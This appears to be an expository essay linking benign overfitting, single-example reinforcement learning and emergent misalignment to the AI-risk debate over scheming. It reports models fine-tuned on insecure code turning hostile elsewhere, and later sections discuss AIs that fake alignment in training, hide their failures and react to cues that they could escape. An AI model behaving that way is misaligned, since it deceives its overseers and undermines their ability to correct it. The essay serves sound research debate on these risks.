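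*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) proves that gradient descent can fit flipped labels benignly while training the attention weights and the rest of a one-layer model together. The proof does not need earlier work's assumptions about how attention behaves during training.

Both analyses use one layer of attention and give each input one label. A language model has many layers, predicts a token at every position and takes its own output as input when generating text. The theorems make it plausible that attention can store noise harmlessly, but they don't predict the damage from repeated text or the effects of hyperfitting.

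### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its own solutions to a problem, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single problem about the force of wind on a sail. The model wrote 1,024 solutions to the problem at each training step. Training on one well-chosen problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0 to as much as 73.6 percent, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

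Before step 100, the model was already solving the sail problem almost every time, but its average score on six math benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Training on a different problem raised the average 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, but it still wrote readable solutions to test problems and scored 74 percent on MATH500.

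The later gains did not come from the perfect training score alone. If seven of eight solutions are correct, training can favor those seven over the eighth, but if all eight are correct, none is better than average and the reward gives no direction. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) makes the same point about problems that a model solves on nearly every attempt. Wang and colleagues also included an entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs whether or not they are correct. Without it, the model improved little after step 150.

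They also changed the stored answer to the sail problem. The original answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, since the precise value rounds to 12.7.

| Training signal | Model learned to give the stored answer? | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| no training | – | 36.0 |
| stored answer 12.8 | yes | 74.8 |
| stored answer 12.7 | yes | 73.4 |
| stored answer 4 | yes | 57.0 |
| a wrong number the model never guessed | no | 64.4 |
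| entropy bonus only | no | 63.4 |

The model that learned the clearly wrong answer 4 scored lower than one with no usable reward, though still far above its starting point. Each score is the best that the run reached, so small differences mean little. A run with every part of the training loss switched off scored 39.8.

Much of the rise from 36.0 probably comes from abilities the model already had. It could do most of the sail problem before training, and the entropy bonus alone produced a large gain. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to answer format, since a scoring program may miss a correct answer in an unexpected place. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, cites their finding that rewarding format alone recovers most of the gain from training on one example.

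Lyu measured the effect of format in other models, which had trained on many math problems. Four models with 7 billion parameters showed large gains on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics when scored with programs copied from public code. When Lyu counted answers wherever the models stated them, 82 percent of that gain disappeared. In a larger model trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Lyu did not test models trained on one example, but the result for the smaller models is a reason for caution about the gains reported for one-example training on science questions.

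The choice of model also matters. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger relative of the model in the main experiment, improved so much on MATH-500 mainly because its earlier training data contained material from the test. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one example worked only for tasks that suited the model's existing abilities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on one example raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters only from 40.8 to 45.8 percent, though training on 1,209 problems gave a slightly lower score.

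### Why the interpolation theorems don't cover reinforcement learning

The theorems on exact fits assume a fixed list of examples drawn independently of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, which change whenever its parameters change. The sail experiment used a single problem, but the model produced about 1.4 million solutions in its first 1,400 steps and learned from this changing set of solutions.

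In linear regression with more features than examples, the gradient normally vanishes only when the model fits every label. In reinforcement learning, the gradient from the reward also vanishes when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 99.9 percent of the time, so training can stall near a reward of zero.

Some rewards have no highest value, such as an unlimited game score or the output of a learned reward model. Others have a maximum that training doesn't reach, as with the model that still failed 23 percent of its attempts after 20 passes. A theorem about the optimum doesn't apply to a system that hasn't reached it, and overoptimization can begin while the reward is still rising.

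Reaching the maximum reward can also make a model worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, so no one has to supply correct answers. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 40 percent of the time and the right answer 30 percent of the time. Training then rewards the wrong answer, and if the model learns to give it every time, it earns the full reward and is never correct. In the experiments, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. These label errors come from the model itself, whereas most theorems on benign overfitting assume random noise that the model can't influence.

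Test scores are still useful when the new problems come from the same source as the training problems, but they can miss some overfitting. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compared ordinary training with a variant that repeatedly filtered the changes to the model's weights. The two methods produced different training rewards but nearly the same test accuracy, and the paper concludes that good test results don't rule out overfitting to the reward. When a system acts in the world, its actions affect which situations it meets next, so the source of new cases isn't fixed.

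### Narrow training data and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can also change behavior far outside the subject of the training examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws, also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It appeared after a single pass through the examples, so it did not depend on repeating the data until the model fit it exactly. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

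In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to fit such data without the side effect. They fine-tuned on one narrow dataset with several learning schedules, which they hoped would reach different solutions. They found no strong solution with similar or lower training loss that behaved better on broad questions. Many other fits may exist, as they do for the eleven points on Runge's function, but changing the schedule did not produce a better one. The search covered only one fine-tuning task, so it doesn't rule out success with other methods.

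The model's earlier training also affected the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. Fine-tuning shifted that activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the evaluation questions, which may be how training on a narrow task affects a model's behavior more broadly.

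None of these studies fully separates the degree of fit from the number of passes and the content of the data. When Hernandez and colleagues increased the number of repeats, the pool of repeated text shrank and the loss on it fell, so fit, passes and content all changed together. Carlsson and colleagues changed the content and kept the number of passes the same, but they measured writing quality rather than alignment. To test emergent misalignment directly, researchers could train models on harmful and harmless data to several levels of loss, and change the learning rate to vary the number of passes needed to reach each level.

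The sail problem is the closest to a controlled comparison. The model trained on the same problem by the same method with a stored answer of either 12.8 or 4, and in both cases it learned to give the stored answer. The 18-point difference on MATH500 therefore came from which answer was rewarded, not from how closely the model fit the reward.

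## The argument in the AI risk debate

In the debate about AI risk, some people cite benign overfitting to answer the worry that hard training on an objective will make a system behave pathologically elsewhere. Written out, their argument is:

- Premise: Large neural networks often reach the lowest possible training loss, or come very close, even when some labels are wrong.
- Premise: These networks usually still predict new examples well.
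- Conclusion: Reaching the optimum of a training objective doesn't by itself make a system behave pathologically.
- Further conclusion: Hard training on an objective gives us little reason to expect pathological behavior from advanced AI.

The premises hold for many image classifiers, and they are enough for the first conclusion. The further conclusion needs another premise, that whatever makes models that fit their training data exactly predict well also prevents other failures. These include large errors on unfamiliar inputs, errors a search can find, and pursuit of a score by unintended means.

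People who dismiss the worry often conflate two claims, that training doesn't reach the optimum of its objective and that reaching it would do no harm. Benign overfitting is evidence only that reaching the optimum can be harmless. It can't show that training falls short of the optimum, because the networks that exhibit it did fit their training data. Training that falls short isn't necessarily safe either. In the experiments with learned reward models, the true quality of the answers could fall while the proxy score was still rising.

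### Whether training reaches its optimum

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks low loss constrains what a network learns much less than many people assume. He criticizes a common way of reasoning about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned during training so that it can pursue other goals later. People who reason this way describe a strategy in English, judge that it would achieve a lower loss than the alternatives, and conclude that training will find it.

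Turner objected that developers often stop training early to save computation. He also cited distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger network's output probabilities. The small network reaches a substantially lower loss this way than it would if trained ordinarily until it stopped improving, so ordinary training misses better parameter settings available to the same network.

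Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who takes scheming seriously, agreed that a model can do well in training without thinking about training. But he thought SGD selects for some combination of low loss and whatever its inductive biases favor. Since nobody knows the exact trade-off, he suggested holding the loss fixed at the level we expect of powerful future models and asking which models the biases favor at that level. Turner denied that we know SGD selects for such a combination.

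In linear regression with more features than examples, Hubinger's procedure gives the right answer, because gradient descent from zero reaches zero loss and picks the exact fit with the smallest norm. Nobody has proved anything as precise for deep networks in general. Turner pointed out that the best theoretical guarantee he knew of capped test error at 2.7 percent for a handwritten-digit network whose measured error was 2 percent. That guarantee is a real achievement, but we can't use it to predict what strategy a complex system will learn.

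If two models both have zero loss, loss can't explain why training would produce one rather than the other. If their loss is above zero, it could even count against scheming, because, as Joe Carlsmith, another AI safety researcher, notes, a model that reasons about its training uses capacity it could have used for the task.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also argue that training misses its objective, but they see this as a reason for alarm. By "objective" they mean the expected loss over the situations a system meets after deployment, not the loss on its training set. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

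- approximation error, because even the best network of a given design is worse than the best possible function;
- estimation error, because the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet;
- optimization error, because the training algorithm doesn't find the best fit to that sample.

A network that fits its training set exactly has minimized its training loss, but its estimation error may still be large. When overfitting is benign, this error shrinks toward zero as the training set grows, provided that the network receives the same kind of data after deployment.

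Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or positive, but optimization error can be negative. In Ranade and Sahai's example, the exact fit had a test error of 0.70, while one pass of SGD with large steps had a test error of 0.07 despite fitting the training labels much worse. The optimization error was therefore −0.63. The total shortfall was still positive, so the SGD model did not satisfy its objective, but it came closer than the exact fit did.

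Maier and colleagues next argue that the objective is itself only a proxy for what developers want. They apply El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, in which the outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors have heavier tails than the true goal. Nobody can measure those tails for human preferences, but Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default because a proxy leaves so many things unconstrained. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize general-purpose systems, and that without one, continued optimization is liable to end in loss of control.

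The unknown tails are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the harmful case is likely. Maier and colleagues also say that their reasoning applies to the gap between training loss and expected loss, but in many double descent experiments the widest networks predicted best. They suggest, among other limits, restricting a model's capacity so that it can't optimize further. This can raise test error, which peaks in networks that are only just large enough to fit their training data.

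### Unspecified variables and extreme values

Another version of the worry comes from ordinary optimization problems. If someone leaves a variable they care about out of the objective, the optimum is likely to set that variable to an extreme value. In the earlier example of an agent dividing its resources between two activities, maximizing the proxy left nothing for the activity that mattered more.

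Quintin Pope, an AI researcher skeptical of many arguments for AI risk, answered that this is largely false of deep learning. Most of a network's parameters don't become extreme during training, although some, such as those in normalization layers, can grow into the hundreds. With a certain kind of initialization, the average change in a parameter shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider.

Pope also argued that optimizing a system for a metric doesn't make the system pursue that metric. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 hard to reduce its loss, but if someone asked GPT-3 to choose its own training text, it wouldn't default to the most predictable text. Similarly, people's visual systems learn to predict upcoming input, but people don't spend their lives in dark rooms to make the predictions easy.

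The observation about parameters doesn't resolve the worry, because the variables people care about are outcomes in the world, not parameters. Small parameters can also add up to a large effect, as the attack on the linear model with 100,000 weak directions showed.

The example of GPT-3 is more persuasive. Gradient descent searched for parameters with low loss, but the model itself doesn't search for ways to lower its loss. The worry applies more directly when developers build a system that does search, such as a program that looks for the outputs with the highest learned reward.

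### The counting argument for overfitting

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a common form of argument in this debate. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith discussed an argument of this kind in his report *Scheming AIs*. In that argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it survive to pursue that goal later. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

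In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay from the AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody about overfitting. Their parody argument is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to predict new examples well, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to find one.

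The parody's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions from pairs to sums. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the functions get all 992 right, since each remaining pair can have any of the 19,999 answers.

Almost none of the functions that fit the training problems can add. Belrose and Pope report that the share with more than 50 percent accuracy on new problems was too small for standard mathematical software to compute. A calculation using logarithms puts the share at roughly one in 10^185,000,000. If all these functions were equally likely, the network would have had no realistic chance of learning addition, but it did generalize to new problems.

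The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions. Belrose and Pope reply that wider networks usually do better and never do worse, if researchers scale the training settings with width in a particular way. In the double descent experiments, which did not use this scaling, test error rose with width over some ranges. The poisoned networks show that bad exact fits exist, so the networks' success can't be due to an inability to represent them.

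They argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. If all side lengths are equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters. If all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. Dice seem to support the principle only because people design them to land on each face equally often.

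A defender of the argument about scheming might apply indifference only to the most fundamental variables, as the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes. If an AI had an internal "goal slot" that explained its behavior, perhaps every goal that could fill the slot would be equally likely. Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They regard a goal as a description of a pattern of behavior, not a separate part that causes it. They also argue that a system with a freely replaceable goal would be inefficient to train, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current task.

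They think even an explicit internal objective might not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. If it searches through enough plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the administrators, because the classifier's most extreme scores would go to plans that exaggerate simple features of its training data. A hospital that never operates is still a serious failure, so the example casts doubt on scheming but supports the concern about hard searches.

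Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody shows that counting functions is a poor way to predict what SGD will find. This removes one reason to expect scheming but doesn't provide evidence against it, so it doesn't support so low a number. Their case against scheming rests on briefer arguments about inductive bias. For example, they say that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues that it could escape.

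They also write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". Critics answered that networks generalize well partly because engineers notice when one generalizes badly, change its data or design, and try again. Engineers can correct the failures they see this way, but a scheming model would try to hide its failures.

### Counting programs instead of functions

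Hubinger objected that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs that produce them. He gave the example of data points arranged in a line. Only one straight line passes through them, while infinitely many other curves do, so counting functions favors the other curves. But a huge number of programs produce the straight line, because anyone can take the shortest one and add bits that do nothing. Complicated curves need longer programs, which leave fewer bits free, so fewer programs produce each of those curves.

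In the addition example, suppose we choose a program's bits by tossing a coin, and a program that adds correctly needs 1,000 particular bits. The chance of getting that program is 2^−1,000. A program that looks up its answers in a random table can have any answers outside the training set, but it must have all 992 training answers right. The chance of that is 19,999^−992, or about 2^−14,173. Addition is therefore more likely by a factor of about 2^13,000, even though nearly all the functions that fit the data are random tables. With fewer than about 70 training problems, the tables would be more likely.

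So counting programs correctly predicts that a learner with enough data will find addition. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, argues that the same kind of count still favors schemers. His reason is that a description of a helpful AI must specify helpfulness, while a description of a schemer can leave the goal unspecified and use whatever random bits are there.

The comparison then depends on whether it takes more bits to specify the intended goal or to make a model scheme. If the intended goal takes 300 bits and scheming takes 100 extra bits, schemers are more likely by a factor of 2^200. If scheming takes 500 extra bits, the intended model is more likely by the same factor. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Byrnes argues that we should take the ability to deceive for granted when we discuss a very capable AI, so the difficulty of acquiring it no longer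 counts against schemers. He accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which would count against schemers if training favors fast programs.

Whether neural networks resemble random programs is a separate question. Turner said he had discussed these ideas with dozens of people, none of whom had made Hubinger's argument about bit strings. Hubinger replied that he had used the formal theory only to show what was wrong with the parody. He was willing to count settings of a network's actual parameters, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do this usefully. Turner's position was similar. Belrose added that a correct calculation would use the probabilities with which developers choose a network's starting parameters. She wouldn't call that a counting argument, since it doesn't assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely.

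Hubinger's objection shows that not every counting argument wrongly predicts overfitting. His version of the argument predicts good generalization, so good generalization can't refute it. But we can't use it to estimate how likely scheming is until someone can count parameter settings.

### Whether evidence about overfitting transfers to goals

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument to a strict count of possible schemers. He argues that because a wide variety of goals would lead to scheming, and we have no strong reason to think SGD favors the other goals, we should give scheming substantial weight. He admits that this isn't especially rigorous. Belrose and Pope say that the hazy version can be parodied with an equally hazy argument about overfitting, and that it still spreads probability over a set of "ways" that nobody has defined.

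To explain why this didn't convince him, Carlsmith imagined a man named Bob who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. We then learn that Bob recently chose among 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Guessing the most numerous option would have been wrong in that case, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant very much.

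The example also illustrates the problem with indifference. Counting by restaurant gives Chinese food a probability of 91 percent, while counting by cuisine gives 33 percent. Carlsmith answers that we still need some way to reason in such cases. If one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder and we know nothing else, it seems right to give any one resident a low probability of guilt, although nobody designed the situation to be random like a die. He thinks critics of indifference should explain why it works there but not for scheming.

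Carlsmith says that evidence about overfitting counts against scheming only if it reveals a property that SGD prefers and schemers lack. One candidate is behaving the same way on training and test data, but a schemer may have this property too, because it pursues the same goal on both. Another is simplicity, in which case we need to know whether schemers are simpler than non-schemers. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more than the simplicity of a schemer's goals.

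His objection is strong because a schemer would deliberately do well on new examples that resemble its training data. We would therefore expect low test error from both a schemer and a model with the intended goal, so finding it hardly changes the odds between them. Direct evidence about SGD's inductive biases could change those odds, and Carlsmith says that such evidence could quickly outweigh his initial guess.

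### Double descent as a reason for concern

Hubinger drew a pessimistic lesson from double descent in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019). Like Nakkiran and colleagues, he attributed the second fall in test error to the wider choice of models that fit the training data exactly past the interpolation threshold. He concluded that SGD's inductive bias, which he took to favor simple and fast models, is critical to the success of machine learning.

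Hubinger thinks the same bias toward simplicity could be dangerous. A program that searches for good actions can be much shorter than a list of rules for every situation, so the bias might favor models that run their own internal search, which he calls mesa-optimizers. The search might also optimize for a proxy that is simpler than the intended objective. He suggested that strong biases like this could even encourage deceptive alignment, another name for scheming.

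*Inductive biases stick around* (2019) argued that these biases will still matter as models and datasets grow, even though in Bayesian statistics enough data usually overwhelm a person's starting assumptions. Past the interpolation threshold, every network already fits the training data, so any further improvement must come from the biases. If they favor simplicity, a large network that fits its data exactly is simpler than a small one that does, despite having more parameters.

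Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted this in comments on Hubinger's second post. He accepted that double descent occurs in some situations but not that it occurs in the vast majority of realistic ones. He found it more plausible that something strange was going on in double descent than that larger models are simpler. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their data, in which case what happens past the threshold wouldn't matter. He argued that human brains also have too few parameters to fit all their data, yet people certainly search for ways to reach their goals, so the case for mesa-optimizers shouldn't depend on double descent.

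The later evidence mostly supports Shah's caution. Early stopping removes most of the second falls in test error that Nakkiran and colleagues found, and language model pretraining usually ends far from an exact fit to the training data. Hubinger's more general point, that inductive bias matters even for large models, doesn't depend on a peak in test error at the threshold.

John Maxwell, another commenter, pointed out that people use "simple" to mean either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave is easy to describe but not smooth, while a random walk, in his example, is smooth but takes a long description. Hubinger's argument depends on a preference for short descriptions, because a search procedure is a compact way to produce complicated behavior. The mathematics of minimum-norm fits concerns a preference for small coefficients, which often makes the fit smooth. Belrose and Pope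 appeal to smoothness when they argue that training disfavors scheming, so the two sides reach opposite conclusions partly because they assume different kinds of simplicity.

### "Many ways to perform well in training"

The dispute revived after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A web page accompanying the book addresses why an AI would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, the page's answer is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

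The commenter, who also considers superintelligence dangerous, objected that this answer would rule out most of what deep learning already does. Image classifiers and speech synthesizers could also have learned countless unintended rules. Language models follow instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't cover. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, although astronomically many strange rules would also have matched those levels.

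One person replied that weighting the possibilities by simplicity doesn't help, because unwanted ways of generalizing still greatly outweigh the wanted ones under any reasonable guess about what networks favor. The commenter answered that the same argument should then apply to image classification too.

Byrnes distinguished the CoinRun agent from an AI that understands its situation and can plan far ahead. Such an AI could perform well in training with any goal, because behaving well would be the best way to pursue it. The CoinRun agent was nowhere near capable of this, so it had to learn something about coins or directions to earn its reward, and changing the levels changed what it learned. Byrnes agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if we can rule out this kind of scheming for other reasons.

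His distinction explains why success with present systems is only weak reassurance about much more capable ones. But it also makes the book's short answer incomplete, because the number of ways to do well in training matters only together with a claim about which ones training favors. Defenders of the pessimistic view can accept this and reply that nobody knows how to choose data for which the simplest fit is an AI that reliably cares about human welfare. The simplicity bias that makes networks generalize well wouldn't solve that problem.

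### Simplicity without a theorem

Hubinger and many of his critics agree that a preference for simple models explains why exact fits predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation has a gap. Classical theory has a theorem connecting simplicity to good generalization, but it concerns the capacity of a whole class of models, so a small class made up entirely of complicated functions gets the same guarantee. In the newer accounts, SGD selects a simple individual model from an enormous class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single model to good prediction.

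One difficulty is that the simplicity of a single model depends on how we describe it. A change of encoding can make a short description long, much as rescaling the Chebyshev polynomials changed which exact fit had the smallest coefficients. The closest results to the missing theorem are PAC-Bayes compression bounds, which limit a model's true error if it has a short enough description in a code chosen before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible in that code. That is an assumption about the problem, which the bounds don't justify.

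The criticism applies to a remark in Hubinger's second post that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, it must be the simpler one according to Occam's razor. If we use "simpler" in this way, the hypothesis that generalizes better is simpler by definition, and double descent can't show that SGD prefers short programs, let alone programs that search. Belrose and Pope make a similar complaint about the claim that schemers are simple. If a short description just means a high probability, calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely.

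Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world itself is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. The way people collect and organize data might also produce simple patterns for networks to find. Or the explanation could differ from one kind of problem to another.

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem explains when a linear regression that fits its training data exactly can still predict well. It states conditions that researchers can check against a particular data set, rather than assuming that small coefficients are good in general. Nobody has found comparable conditions under which training would give a capable AI system the goals its developers intended.
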